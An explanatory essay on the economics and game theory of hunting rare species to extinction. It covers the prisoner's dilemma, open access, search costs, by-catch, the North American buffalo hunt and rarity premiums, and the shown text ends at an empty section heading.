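# Why hunting the last individuals of a rare species can be individually rational

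## The choice facing a hunter when few animals are left

Hunters have driven some animal species extinct and reduced others, including several whales and rhinoceroses, to small remnants. Economists treat a wild population as a stock that yields an income. Hunters can take the surplus the animals produce each year, but killing the last breeders ends that income for good. Two fields offer explanations for why a hunter might kill them anyway: resource economics, which studies how people use fish, forests and game over time, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In both, a hunter may know exactly what will follow and still kill the last animals because doing so pays best.

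A choice is *individually rational* when it gives the chooser the highest payoff available, given what the others do. Calling a choice rational in this sense does not mean approving of it or claiming that the hunters do well as a group.

### Two hunters and the last herd

Suppose two hunters know where the last herd of a species lives. The herd would sell for 220, and finding and killing it costs 120, so hunting it today nets 100. If it sold for only 100, the trip would lose 20 and neither hunter would go. If both leave the herd alone for a year, it breeds and its net value grows by 20% to 120, which they split equally when they sell it. Both discount future income at a rate δ of 10% a year, so next year's 120 is worth 120/1.10 = 109.1 today, or 54.5 each.

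If one hunter kills the herd now while the other holds back, that hunter nets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both hunt now, they split the animals and the costs and net 50 each. In the table, hunter A's payoff comes first.

| | B spares | B kills |
|---|---|---|
| **A spares** | 54.5, 54.5 | 0, 100 |
| **A kills** | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

If B spares the herd, A gets 54.5 by sparing it too and 100 by killing it. If B kills the herd, A gets nothing by sparing it and 50 by joining in. Whatever B does, A gets more by killing, which makes killing A's *dominant strategy*. The same is true for B, so both kill and each gets 50, although each would have got 54.5 if both had spared the herd.

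This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran an experiment with such a game in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who each do better by confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard test, which ranks four payoffs. From highest to lowest, they must be the payoffs for defecting alone (here 100), cooperating together (54.5), defecting together (50) and cooperating alone (0).

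The outcome in which both hunters kill is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. A hunter who switched to sparing would get nothing instead of 50. Joint sparing is not an equilibrium because either hunter could gain 45.5 by killing instead.

Because killing is the dominant choice, each hunter has to know only their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out for the general game. A does not have to believe that B is greedy or predict what B will do. A promise not to kill does not help either if nobody can enforce it. Diekert (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Commons from a Game-Theoretic Perspective*, notes that if the prisoners have agreed to stay silent and one of them honours the agreement, the other still gains by talking. Similarly, if B keeps a promise not to kill, A can take the whole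 herd.

The two hunters together lose a modest 9.1. The table leaves out everyone else, including people who would pay to see the animals and people who just want the species to exist, so the public's loss could be far larger without changing either hunter's choice.

### What changes when the herd grows slowly

If the herd's net value grows by 5% in the year instead of 20%, waiting yields 105, which is worth 95.5 today, or 47.7 for each hunter. The other three cells of the table stay the same. Killing is still the dominant strategy, but joint killing now pays each hunter 50, while joint restraint pays 47.7. Because the reward for joint restraint no longer exceeds the punishment for joint killing, the hunters no longer face a dilemma. Even if a court would enforce any contract between them, they would agree to kill the herd today.

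A *sole owner*, a single person, firm or state that controls all hunting of a population and receives all its future value, would do the same. At 5% growth, killing now is worth 100 and waiting is worth 95.5, so the owner kills. At 20% growth, waiting is worth 109.1, so the owner waits.

More generally, let V be the herd's net value today, g its yearly growth rate and δ the discount rate. Waiting is worth V(1 + g)/(1 + δ) and killing is worth V, so waiting is better exactly when g is greater than δ. The number of hunters doesn't affect this comparison, because it divides both sides equally. When restraint is worthwhile, whether the hunters can achieve it depends on the rivalry between them. Sparing the herd for a year only postpones the kill, but an owner faces the same comparison next year and will wait again if the herd still grows faster than δ. The mathematician Colin Clark worked out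 this comparison for an owner of a whole population in the 1970s.

The two hunters may also differ in patience. Suppose B is in debt and discounts the future at 30%. B's half of next year's 120 is then worth 46.2, less than the 50 from joint killing, while A's half is still worth 54.5. A would therefore want a pact and B would not, even if both could trust it.

Fast enough growth would remove the temptation to kill. For A to prefer sparing when B spares, half of next year's discounted value has to reach 100, so the herd's net value would have to grow by at least 120% in the year, far faster than any whale or rhinoceros breeds. Above that rate, the game becomes what Diekert calls a coordination problem. Both hunters sparing and both killing are equilibria, and the hunters need only trust each other to pick the better one.

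| Case | Both spare | One kills alone | Both kill | Sole owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 220, growth 20% | 54.5 each | 100 and 0 | 50 each | Waits |
| Price 220, growth 5% | 47.7 each | 100 and 0 | 50 each | Kills |
| Price 100 | 0 each | −20 and 0 | −10 each | Stays at home |

Three separate factors explain the results in these rows. A trip pays only if the price of the animals exceeds the cost of hunting them. Rivalry leads two hunters to kill a herd that a single owner would have kept. Impatience, meaning a discount rate above the herd's growth rate, leads even a single owner to kill it. A remedy for one factor may do nothing about another. Giving one hunter secure title to the herd saves it at 20% growth but not at 5%. An expected fine of more than 100 would stop the killing in either case, as long as it was enforced.

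### How fast a small population grows

The growth rate in the example has to come from somewhere, and the usual starting point is *logistic growth*. A small population with plenty of food and space grows by a nearly constant percentage each year. As it fills its habitat, food and space run short and growth slows. It stops at the *carrying capacity*, the largest population the habitat can support. With x for the population, r for its maximum growth rate and K for carrying capacity, the yearly increase is

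dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K).

In a population with a maximum growth rate r of 20% a year and a carrying capacity K of 1,000 animals, 20 survivors add about four animals a year, which is growth of 19.6%. Five hundred animals add 50, the most this population can add in a year, but that is only 10% growth. Nine hundred add 18, or 2%. The last few animals therefore add few young but have the highest percentage growth, and a hunter or owner compares that percentage with the discount rate δ.

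Hunting enters as a subtraction. If hunters put in effort E (days at sea, say), and each unit of effort takes a share q of the population, the catchability, they remove qEx animals a year:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) − qEx.

Diekert states the same balance for any growth function. The stock rises when natural growth exceeds the harvest, falls when the harvest is larger, and holds steady when the two are equal.

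The two-hunter example fits this model only roughly. It assumes that a fifth more animals means a fifth more profit, which holds if price and cost per animal stay fixed. Animals usually become cheaper to find as they become more numerous, which would add to the gain from waiting. The logistic formula also tends to overestimate the growth of very small populations. It assumes that a handful of animals multiplies at almost the full rate r, but they may fail to find mates, or may all be old or all male. A hunter who knows this will expect less from waiting than the formula predicts, and so has more reason to kill now.

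### From two hunters to many

The idea that shared access leads to overuse is much older than game theory. In 1833 the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted" compared with those in the enclosed fields next to it. His answer, which Simon Fairlie quotes in The Land (2009), was that a farmer who adds cattle to a private field that is already full gains nothing, because they eat what the farmer's other animals would have eaten. On a common, the extra cattle eat grass that would have fed everyone's animals, so the farmer who added them bears only a small part of the loss.

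In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin put rough numbers on Lloyd's pasture example. An extra animal is worth nearly +1 to the herdsman who owns it, while the overgrazing it causes is a loss of 1 shared by all the herdsmen. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin used the pasture, which is now the part people remember, to illustrate an argument mainly about human population growth.

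A hunter has an even stronger incentive to overuse a shared resource than Lloyd's farmer, who shares only the grass and owns the cattle, because a hunter doesn't own an animal until it is dead.

If there are ten hunters instead of two and growth is still 20%, each gets 10.9 (a tenth of 109.1) when all spare the herd and 10 when all kill. A hunter who kills alone still gets 100, and anyone who spares while somebody else kills gets nothing. The game fits the definition of a many-person prisoner's dilemma in TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 21* (2010): defecting is dominant for every player, and all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. With ten hunters, the gain from breaking a general agreement rises from 45.5 to 89.1, while the group's gain from keeping it is still 9.1, now split ten ways. Partial restraint gains the group nothing, because the hunters' total is 100 whether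 one of them kills or all ten do, and reaches 109.1 only if all hold back.

It is less clear whether Hardin's pasture is a prisoner's dilemma. The Delft slides class it as one. Diekert argues that it isn't, because universal overgrazing is not a Nash equilibrium. If everyone overgrazes and the pasture yields nothing, a herdsman who kept the extra cow at home would do better than one who added it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead assumes that a ruined pasture cannot get worse, and finds a "mild" dilemma, in which defecting is never worse than cooperating and is sometimes better. Diekert's objection does not apply to the last herd, because a hunter who stays at home while others kill it saves nothing and gives up a share.

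A more damaging criticism of Hardin concerns the word "commons". Under *open access*, anyone may hunt and no one can keep others out, while under *common property*, a defined group manages the resource. In *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy* (1975), Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop insist that common property has never meant everybody's property, and they call it a self-contradiction to apply the term to unowned fish on the high seas. Owners of common property have equal rights of use and exclude outsiders. European villagers limited each household's grazing to something like one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese. The Acholi of Uganda similarly restricted hunting by enforcing closed seasons on game.

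Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, likewise find that Hardin confused open access with commons, and that his pasture story assumed the herdsmen could not talk to one another and find ways to cooperate. They accept that the tragedy can happen, citing the political economist Elinor Ostrom. She spent much of her career studying commons that had survived, but still found that people who decide independently and anonymously, focusing on their immediate payoff, tend to overharvest an open-access resource. Hardin conceded the point in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), where he called leaving out the adjective "unmanaged" the most serious mistake of his original essay.

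Open access changes the kind of problem hunters face. With no limit on entry, hunters keep arriving until there is no profit left in a trip, a point economists call the open-access equilibrium. Diekert adds that if each user is too small to affect the others, game theory no longer applies, because nobody has any reason to consider anyone else's move. That may be true of a large fishery, but not of the last herd, which a single hunter can finish in one trip. Even if A and B found a way to trust each other and settled on 54.5 each, a third hunter who had promised nothing would net 100 by getting there first.

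## The case that rising search costs end the hunt first

The two hunters who found the last herd paid 120 to kill it, regardless of how hard the animals were to find. In most hunts, the cost per animal rises as animals become scarcer, because a crew that used to find ten a day now finds one for the same daily wages. If buyers keep paying the same price, the next animal eventually costs more to find than it sells for, and a hunter who cares only about money stops hunting. Economists call this *economic extinction*, when hunting ends because it no longer pays, while some animals are still alive. It requires no law, goodwill or agreement between hunters.

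Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006) set out this standard view in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* to argue against it, because they think buyers often pay more for rare species. They accept that if the price stays constant, the species can recover once hunting stops, provided it faces no other danger at low numbers.

### Where open-access hunting settles

The usual formal version is the Gordon–Schaefer model, named after the economist H. Scott Gordon and the fisheries biologist Milner Schaefer. Its first equation is the balance between growth and hunting given earlier:

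dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) − qEx.

The second equation describes the hunters. One unit of effort, say a day's hunting, kills qx animals, which sell for pqx, and the day costs c. When pqx exceeds c, hunting makes a profit and more people take it up. When pqx is below c, people leave. Courchamp and colleagues write this as

dE/dt = α(pqxE − cE),

where α measures how quickly hunters respond to profit. Effort stops changing when a day's hunting just pays for itself, which happens at

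x = c/(pq).

The growth rate r does not appear in this formula. It affects how much hunting the population can support, but not how many animals remain. The cost of killing one animal is c/(qx), so halving the population doubles that cost. As x approaches zero, the cost rises without limit and eventually exceeds any fixed price. Courchamp and colleagues add that the population approaches this equilibrium from any starting point, as long as hunting is profitable when the population is at carrying capacity.

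Suppose a habitat can hold 1,000 animals (K) and their maximum annual growth rate (r) is 0.1. An animal sells for 100, a day's hunting costs 20, and the catchability (q) is 0.001. Under hunting, the population settles at 20/(100 × 0.001) = 200 animals. At that size it grows by 16 animals a year, and hunters need 80 days to kill that many. Sales bring in 1,600 and the 80 days cost 1,600, so there is no profit.

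A sole owner would do better. If the owner holds the population steady at x and kills only the yearly growth, the yearly profit is

pr(x − c/(pq))(1 − x/K) = 10(x − 200)(1 − x/1,000).

This is zero at 200 animals and again at 1,000, and it peaks halfway between them, at 600. The owner then kills 24 animals a year in 40 days and earns 1,600. (This owner values next year's income as highly as this year's. An impatient owner would keep fewer animals.)

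| | Animals | Yearly kill | Days of hunting | Sales | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access, price 100 | 200 | 16 | 80 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Sole owner, price 100 | 600 | 24 | 40 | 2,400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Open access, price 200 | 100 | 9 | 90 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Sole owner, price 200 | 550 | 24.75 | 45 | 4,950 | 900 | 4,050 |

At a price of 100, the open-access hunters work twice as many days as the owner and bring home two thirds as many animals. Half of the owner's 1,600 profit is spent on the extra days of hunting, and the other half is lost because there are fewer animals to sell. In this model, open access is wasteful but does not cause extinction. Rivalry cannot push the population below 200 for long, because at 199 animals a day's hunting brings in 19.90 and costs 20. At that point a hunter does better to stay at home whatever anyone else does, as was true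 for the two hunters when the herd sold for only 100.

Doubling the price lowers the open-access population to 100, and a price ten times the original lowers it to 20. The formula never gives zero, but animals come in whole numbers, so a result below one means in practice that none are left. In this example, killing the last animal costs 20,000, and the result falls below one if an animal sells for more than that. Hunters can therefore wipe out a species that is valuable enough, even if its price never changes.

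Hunters can also drive a population below its equilibrium if they are slow to quit. Suppose they still hunt 150 days a year when the population reaches 200. They kill 30 animals a year while natural growth replaces only 16, so numbers keep falling until enough hunters quit. Those who have already paid for boats or wagons may be slow to do so. *Dynamic patterns of overexploitation in fisheries* uses a dynamic model and finds that in many cases fishing continued until the yield was close to zero, with effort rising even as the fish ran out. Some fish can remain when the yield is near zero, so this finding is compatible with economic extinction, but the remnant is much smaller than the equilibrium formula would suggest.

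### Animals that stay easy to find

The model assumes that halving the number of animals halves the catch per day. That is reasonable if the animals are spread evenly over a fixed area and hunters search at random. It is wrong for animals that gather in herds, schools or flocks, or that retreat to the best patch of habitat as their numbers fall, so that hunters only need to know where the patch is.

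In *Range contraction enables harvesting to extinction*, Burgess, Costello and colleagues (2017) allow for this by replacing the catch qEx with qEx^β. The exponent β is roughly the percentage by which a day's catch falls when the population falls by 1%. In Gordon and Schaefer's model, β is 1. If β is 0, the last animal costs no more to find than the first, so if hunting was ever profitable, it stays profitable to the end. If a species' range shrinks faster than its numbers, the survivors become more crowded, so β can be negative, and finding an animal gets cheaper as the species declines.

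The value of β makes a large difference. Suppose again that each animal sells for 100 and that finding one costs 20 when there are 1,000.

| β | Population at which hunting stops paying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 0.56 | about 56 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.25 | fewer than 2 |
| 0 | none: hunting always pays |

Burgess and colleagues found estimates of β for 39 aquatic populations, with a median of 0.56. β was below 1 in 32 of the populations and below 0.5 in 14. Search costs in these fisheries usually rise as the animals become scarce, but more slowly than in the classical argument.

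A shrinking range explains only some of this. Among 142 harvested populations of marine fish and invertebrates, the median change in range was just 0.03% for each 1% change in numbers. The exceptions include Atlantic and Pacific bluefin tuna, whose ranges shrank faster than their numbers, so fishing them to extinction might be profitable even without a rise in price. Fishers' skill and equipment, such as floating devices that attract fish, also keep catches up.

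On land the effect may be stronger. Burgess and colleagues found figures for 17 mammal populations and one game bird, and in ten of these the range shrank more than half as fast as the population. For the Bengal tiger and the Asian elephant it shrank faster than the population. Most of the mammal populations were in the Western Ghats of India, so the sample is a weak guide to land animals in general. *Global correlates of range contractions and expansions in terrestrial mammals* has a much broader scope and finds that large-bodied species have lost much of their range, in some cases over 70%. But a species that loses most of its range can also become sparse in what remains, and a hunter's costs depend on its density there.

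Technology can have a similar effect. *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions* (Taylor and Weder, 2023) links the extinction of the passenger pigeon, a North American bird that gathered in large flocks, to the telegraph, which made hunters more productive by spreading information quickly. In the Gordon–Schaefer model, this gain in productivity is a rise in catchability (q), and doubling q lowers the surviving population as much as doubling the price does.

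### When another species pays for the trip

The classical argument also assumes that income from the rare animal has to cover the cost of looking for it. *Opportunistic exploitation* (Branch, Lobo and Purcell, 2013) describes hunters, fishers and loggers who start with the most valuable species and move on to more common ones once it is scarce, but still take the valuable species whenever they come across it. Income from the common species covers the cost of the search, so the hunter only has to decide whether the rare animal in front of them is worth killing. Whalers hunting fin whales, for example, also took the blue whales they came across.

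In the running example, suppose a more common species supports 120 days of hunting a year, whatever happens to the rare one. Over those days, hunters kill the rare animals at a rate of 12% a year. The rare population can grow by at most 10% a year, so it shrinks by at least 2% a year, and near the end it halves roughly every 35 years. Any effort above r/q, here 100 days, leads to extinction. The cost of a day's hunting no longer matters, and the price only has to cover the effort of killing and carrying an animal already found.

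Hunters will keep up that much effort only if the common species is abundant and brings in enough gross revenue. In *Modeling opportunistic exploitation*, Thurner, Converse and Branch (2021) found that these two factors had the most influence on the danger to the rare species, and that how fast the common species grows and how easy it is to catch mattered less. They conclude that valuable rare species are most at risk alongside abundant species of low value.

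Sharks may be an example. Taylor and Weder report that people who eat shark-fin soup are largely indifferent to which species the fin came from, so fishers can keep fishing after the slow-breeding sharks become scarce. Catches of the porbeagle, a slow breeder, peaked at 9,674 tonnes in 1964 and have been around 100 tonnes or less since 2015. Catches of the faster-breeding blue shark peaked only in 2012, at 167,639 tonnes. Catches can also fall because governments restrict fishing, so these figures don't show directly how many porbeagles remain.

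Fishers can kill a rare animal that has no market price if they catch it by accident, as *by-catch*. The vaquita, a small porpoise that lives only in Mexico's Gulf of California, drowns in gillnets set for fish and shrimp. Fishers are not looking for it, so its scarcity gives them no reason to stop. The number of nets depends on the price of fish and shrimp. Setting another net is individually rational for each fisher, and the last vaquita can die without anyone deciding to kill it. According to *Over 90 endangered fish and invertebrates are caught in industrial fisheries*, the law in many cases also lets industrial fleets catch threatened species, whatever their conservation status.

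A hunter may also have several of these incentives at once. *Multiple incentives to harvest can increase the extinction risk of rare species*, a 2023 paper by Ryan Almeida, Juan Bonachela and Julie Lockwood, models hunting of the ground pangolin, a scaly African anteater. In the model, hunters divide their time between pursuing pangolins and hunting several species together, and buyers pay more as pangolins become rarer. The two incentives together deplete the pangolins faster and make extinction significantly more likely than either does alone. Although the market is simulated, the result suggests that estimates based on a single species can be too optimistic, because other game keeps hunters in the field when pangolins alone would not cover the cost of the trip.

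### Populations too small to recover

Even if the hunters do go home, the survivors may be too few to rebuild, a danger that the logistic formula leaves out. Taylor and Weder use a growth formula with a minimum viable population M:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)(x/M − 1).

Below M the last bracket is negative, and the population shrinks even without hunting. If the herd in the running example needs 150 animals to sustain itself, a price of 200 leads to extinction, because hunting pays until only 100 animals are left and the herd then dies out even after the hunters stop. At a price of 100 they stop at 200 animals, but the margin is only 50, and overshooting or a hard winter could easily remove it.

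A minimum size also limits how much steady hunting a population can stand. Let v be M/K, the share of the carrying capacity that the population needs to survive. If hunters take a constant share of the animals each year, Taylor and Weder's formula gives certain extinction once that share exceeds

r(1 − v)²/(4v).

With r at 10% and v at 0.2, the limit is 8% a year. If farmers then clear half the habitat, K halves, v doubles to 0.4 and the limit drops to 2.25%. Hunters who kept taking 5%, which had been sustainable, would then drive the species extinct.

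### The North American buffalo

Hunters nearly drove the plains bison, or buffalo, to extinction when a hide sold for about three dollars. *Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor 2011) puts the bison population of North America in the sixteenth century at 25 to 30 million. Settlers took more than a hundred years to clear the animals from the land east of the Mississippi, by farming it and hunting for food. In 1865 some 10 to 15 million were left, mostly on the Great Plains, and observers expected them to decline just as slowly. Hunters killed nearly all of them in little more than ten years, starting in 1871.

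Before the 1870s a dead buffalo was not worth much. The meat spoiled because railway cars had no refrigeration. Hunters could sell a thick winter coat as a robe, but a skin taken in summer, or from most of the southern plains, was almost worthless because nobody had a cheap way to turn it into leather. In 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a way. The London *Times* reported in 1872 that New York dealers had first tried American tanners, who could not make the hides soft. The dealers then sent several bales to England and received an order for 10,000 more. George "Hodoo" Brown, who was hunting buffalo for meat in May 1871, recalled other hunters telling him to take the skins and leave the rest. "What the devil would I do with the hides?" he asked. They gave him the name of a dealer in Leavenworth, Kansas, who would send a check.

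Manufacturers used buffalo leather for boot soles and the belts that drove factory machines. The boom was well under way by 1872, and the southern herd was gone by 1879. Sioux lands to the north had been too dangerous for hunters, but they moved in after the army broke Sioux resistance. By 1883 the northern hunt was failing too, and in the late 1880s fewer than 100 wild buffalo remained in the Great Plains states.

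The price of buffalo hides stayed fairly steady during the slaughter because buffalo leather could replace leather from heavy cattle hides, and the world market in hides was huge. Even in 1875, the peak year, buffalo made up only 3–4% of world hide exports. Taylor estimates that hunters received $2.81 a hide in 1871, $2.12 in 1878 and $2.38 in 1883. In a purely American market, millions of extra hides would have pushed the price down and many hunters would have quit. Because the price also did not climb as the herds disappeared, governments and ranchers had little warning of scarcity and little reason to protect the animals.

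The Gordon–Schaefer model assumes a fixed price, as when a hunted product has a perfect substitute. Burgess and colleagues argue that such a substitute tends to prevent hunting for profit from causing extinction, because it stops the price from rising as the species becomes rare. Cattle hide was nearly a perfect substitute for buffalo hide, but it also kept the price of buffalo hide from falling while there were still millions of buffalo to kill.

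Rising search costs should still have stopped the hunt, and Taylor's figures allow a rough estimate of when. A good four-man crew could kill and skin 60 buffalo a day, or 1,500 in a month of 25 working days, worth $4,500 at $3 each. The four men would have earned about $200 a month between them as ranch hands. Leaving aside ammunition and wagons, they were better off hunting as long as they got 67 hides a month, fewer than three a day. If their kill had fallen in proportion to the number of buffalo, they would have quit when about 4% were left. That is roughly half a million animals from a population of 10 to 15 million, several thousand times as many as survived.

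The most likely explanation is that a day's kill did not fall in proportion to the number of buffalo. Buffalo lived in herds, and a crew that found one could shoot as many animals as its two skinners could handle, so hunting stayed productive until very few herds were left. Some of the last kills may also have been for robes and trophies, which, unlike plain hides, rose in price during the northern slaughter.

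Nobody counted the kill as it happened, so Taylor estimated it by converting the value of American hide exports into numbers of hides and subtracting the likely share from cattle. By this estimate, the United States exported about six million buffalo hides between 1871 and 1883. Hunters ruined or lost many more, especially in the early years, so the total kill behind those exports was close to nine million. European import records provide a check. Outside the slaughter years, the United States supplied almost none of the raw hides that Britain and France imported, but between 1872 and 1879 its share rose by four to five percentage points.

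Taylor calls the case largely circumstantial, but the rival explanations fit the timing and scale less well. The Union Pacific Railroad had crossed buffalo country by 1867, four or five years before the boom. Accounts of soldiers killing buffalo describe tens or hundreds at a time, not millions. Canada is harder to explain by the hide trade. Native and Métis hunters there wiped out a smaller herd by 1879, mainly for food, robes and the dried-meat provisions that the Hudson's Bay Company bought. Hunters evidently didn't need the new tanning process to destroy a herd, though it helps explain how they killed millions so quickly on the American plains.

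The United States could have limited the hunt. It already limited the fur seal harvest on Alaska's Pribilof Islands to 100,000 a year, and Taylor suggests that taxing hide exports at the ports would have avoided the need to police the plains. In 1874 Congress passed a bill that would have let only Native hunters kill female buffalo on federal land, but President Grant let it lapse unsigned. Grant's interior secretary, Columbus Delano, had written the year before that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because it would make Native Americans depend on farming.

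A few ranchers, including Charles Goodnight in Texas, caught some of the last buffalo and bred them on private land, where they could keep hunters out. Taylor thinks these private herds probably saved the species before federal protection arrived in the mid-1890s. Almost all the buffalo alive today descend from five such herds.

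## The case that rarity itself pays the final hunters

The price of buffalo hides stayed steady as the herds disappeared because buyers could use cattle hide instead. But some buyers want an animal partly because few are left, so a common species is no substitute. They pay a *rarity premium*, an extra amount for the species' scarcity. If the premium grows faster than the cost of finding the animals, hunters can earn more from the last animals than from the first.

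Courchamp and colleagues assume that a species becomes more valuable as it becomes rarer, and that buyers want it enough to keep the market price above the rising cost of finding and killing it. They think this could happen with hobby collections, hunting trophies, luxury goods, exotic pets and traditional medicines. They also include ecotourism, where visitors who come to see a rare animal may disturb it.

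### Where price overtakes cost

Their change to the Gordon–Schaefer model is small. They replace the fixed price p with a price p(x) that rises as the population x falls. A day's hunting still kills qx animals and costs c, so effort now changes according to

dE/dt = α(p(x)qxE − cE).

Hunting breaks even where p(x) = c/(qx). With a fixed price this happens at only one population size, but if the price rises as the population shrinks, it can happen at two.

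The running example has room for 1,000 animals, a maximum growth rate of 10% and a cost of 20,000/x to kill one animal when x are left. If the price is now 80 + 800,000/x², it equals the old price of 100 when 200 animals are left and rises well above that as the number falls further.

| Animals alive | Price of one | Cost of killing one | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
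| 100 | 160 | 200 | −40 |
| 50 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 25 | 1,360 | 800 | 560 |
| 10 | 8,080 | 2,000 | 6,080 |

The herd can settle at 200, as before. If disease cuts it to 150, hunting loses money, hunters leave and the herd recovers. If it grows to 300, hunting makes a profit and more hunters arrive.

Hunting also breaks even at 50 animals, but there any small disturbance pushes the herd further from 50. Hunters leave a herd of 60, so it grows. A herd of 40 attracts hunters, and once they kill animals faster than the herd replaces them, the price rises and attracts more hunters. Economists call this an *unstable equilibrium*. On this argument, 50 is a threshold below which the herd goes extinct.

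Such a threshold exists only if, below some population size, somebody is always willing to pay more than c/(qx), however high that cost climbs. A rising price alone is not enough. Courchamp and colleagues admit that this is the harder assumption to test, since higher costs normally raise prices and put buyers off. But a few buyers who want the last animals at any price would be enough. The species would then disappear before the hunting stopped, the opposite of economic extinction.

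Clark derived a supply curve that shows the same result. It gives the number of animals hunters can kill each year indefinitely at each price. In the running example, a price of 25 leaves 800 animals and a yearly kill of 16. A price of 40 leaves 500 animals and a kill of 25, the most the herd can sustain. At 100 the kill is back to 16, and at 400 it is under 5. The curve bends backward above 40 because higher prices reduce the sustainable yearly kill.

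Far along the backward bend of the supply curve, doubling the price halves the herd and roughly halves the sustainable kill. If buyers cut their purchases by more than half when the price doubles, demand falls faster than supply, and the supply and demand curves meet only once. If they cut back by less than half, the curves can meet again at a higher price, above which buyers want more animals each year than the herd can replace.

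### Natural and human-made thresholds

Courchamp and colleagues call this feedback the *anthropogenic Allee effect*. Rarity raises the price faster than the search cost, so hunting drives a small population to extinction. In a natural Allee effect, named after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, animals survive or breed less well when there are few of them. They may fail to find mates, and species that raise their young in groups may have too few helpers. Gross (2006), in *A Human Taste for Rarity Spells Disaster for Endangered Species*, adds that small groups lose the benefits of hunting in packs or feeding together for protection from predators. Plants that depend on pollinators may also become too rare to attract enough visits, according to *Ecological theory of mutualism*.

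A strong effect creates a threshold below which a herd dies out even if nobody hunts it, like the minimum viable population M in Taylor and Weder's growth formula.

In the anthropogenic version, the animals may still breed normally. The threshold depends on what hunters earn, so it moves when prices or wages change and disappears if buyers lose interest. A species can also face both thresholds. If the herd in the running example needed 80 animals to sustain itself, it would start dying out below 80, well before the rarity premium made hunting profitable again at 50.

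### How steeply the price has to rise

Courchamp and colleagues argued mainly from a diagram of price and cost. Holden and McDonald-Madden (2017), in *High prices for rare species can drive large populations extinct*, worked out how the population and the hunting effort change together over time. They use the price rule

P(x) = a + b/x^z.

Here a is the minimum price, which buyers pay even when the species is abundant, and a + b is the price when one animal is left. The exponent z sets how steeply the price rises as the population falls. If a is zero, a 1% fall in the population raises the price by about z%. In the running example, a is 80, b is 800,000 and z is 2.

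With a at zero, price equals cost at

x* = (c/(bq))^(1/(1 − z)),

as long as z is not 1. What happens around that point depends on whether the price rises more or less steeply than the search cost, which goes up by about 1% for each 1% fall in numbers.

| z | As animals become scarce | Result with logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Price rises more slowly than cost | The population swings up and down and settles at x*, if that is below K |
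| Exactly 1 | Price and cost rise in step | Extinction if b exceeds c/q; recovery to K if b is below it |
| Above 1 | Price rises faster than cost | Extinction or recovery to K, depending on herd size and hunting effort; always extinction if x* is above K |

A rarity premium can therefore shrink a herd without wiping it out. When z is below 1, the danger comes from swings in the numbers of hunters and animals, which resemble predator-prey cycles. Hunters multiply while hunting is profitable, kill too many animals, and then leave until the herd recovers. If x* is far below the carrying capacity, the swings are large, die down slowly and can bring the herd close to zero. Holden and McDonald-Madden think extinction is likely in such cases, because chance events or a natural Allee effect can kill off a herd at its low point.

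The threshold of z = 1 also assumes that halving the population doubles the search cost. For animals that gather in herds or schools, the cost rises by only β% when numbers fall by 1%, and the price has to rise faster than that for hunting the last animals to be profitable. At the median β of 0.56 that Burgess and colleagues found in fisheries, a z of 0.6 would be enough.

### Why the number of hunters matters

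Holden and McDonald-Madden show that whether a herd survives depends on both its size and how much hunting is already going on, because hunters take time to respond to profits and losses. The diagram of price and cost accounts only for the herd's size.

In the running example, the current amount of hunting can move a herd across the threshold of 50, above which it should recover and below which it should die out. With 150 days of hunting a year, a herd of 60 loses nine animals a year to hunters and replaces fewer than six. At that effort it falls below 50 in a little over three years, unless enough hunters quit first. With only ten days of hunting a year, a herd of 40 loses less than one animal a year and gains almost four, so it passes 50 in under three years if new hunters are slow to arrive.

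On a graph of hunting effort against herd size, a line separates extinction from recovery. The line is steep if the animals breed quickly, hunting is expensive or hunters respond quickly to profit, and the outcome then depends almost entirely on herd size. It is flatter if the animals are easy to catch or sell for more, and the number of hunters already in the field then matters more.

If the minimum price a is zero and z is above 1, an abundant animal sells for less than it costs to kill, so nobody hunts it. Hunting would then begin only if a natural disaster or some other misfortune pushed the population below the threshold. With even a small minimum price, hunting an abundant species is profitable because the animals are so easy to find, and hunting alone can drive the species to extinction.

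The running example has a minimum price of 80. At 1,000 animals, a day's hunting brings in about 81 and costs 20, so more people start hunting. By the time the herd has fallen to 200, they may be hunting far more than the 80 days a year it can support. At 300 days, they kill 60 animals a year while the herd replaces 16. Below 200 they lose money, but a day still brings in at least 16 because the rarity premium makes up for some of the lost catch. At a fixed price of 100, a day's income would drop to 5 by the time 50 animals were left, giving hunters a much stronger reason to quit. If they keep up 300 days a year, the herd falls from 200 to 50 in under seven years, and then hunting becomes profitable again.

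The minimum price can be tiny compared with the price of the last animal. In one set of simulations, Holden and McDonald-Madden set it at 0.004, while the last animal would sell for 0.504. They find that with a minimum price, populations near carrying capacity can head for extinction even if hunting starts out very low. Populations survive only within a limited range of starting sizes and hunting efforts. If hunters respond faster, a population within that range can withstand more hunting at the start, but the range of population sizes that survive does not widen.

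A high enough minimum price removes the threshold. When z is 2, price exceeds cost at every population size if a is above c²/(4bq²), which is 125 in the running example. Hunting is then always profitable, so the herd dies out whatever its starting size.

### Three price rules for the same elephants

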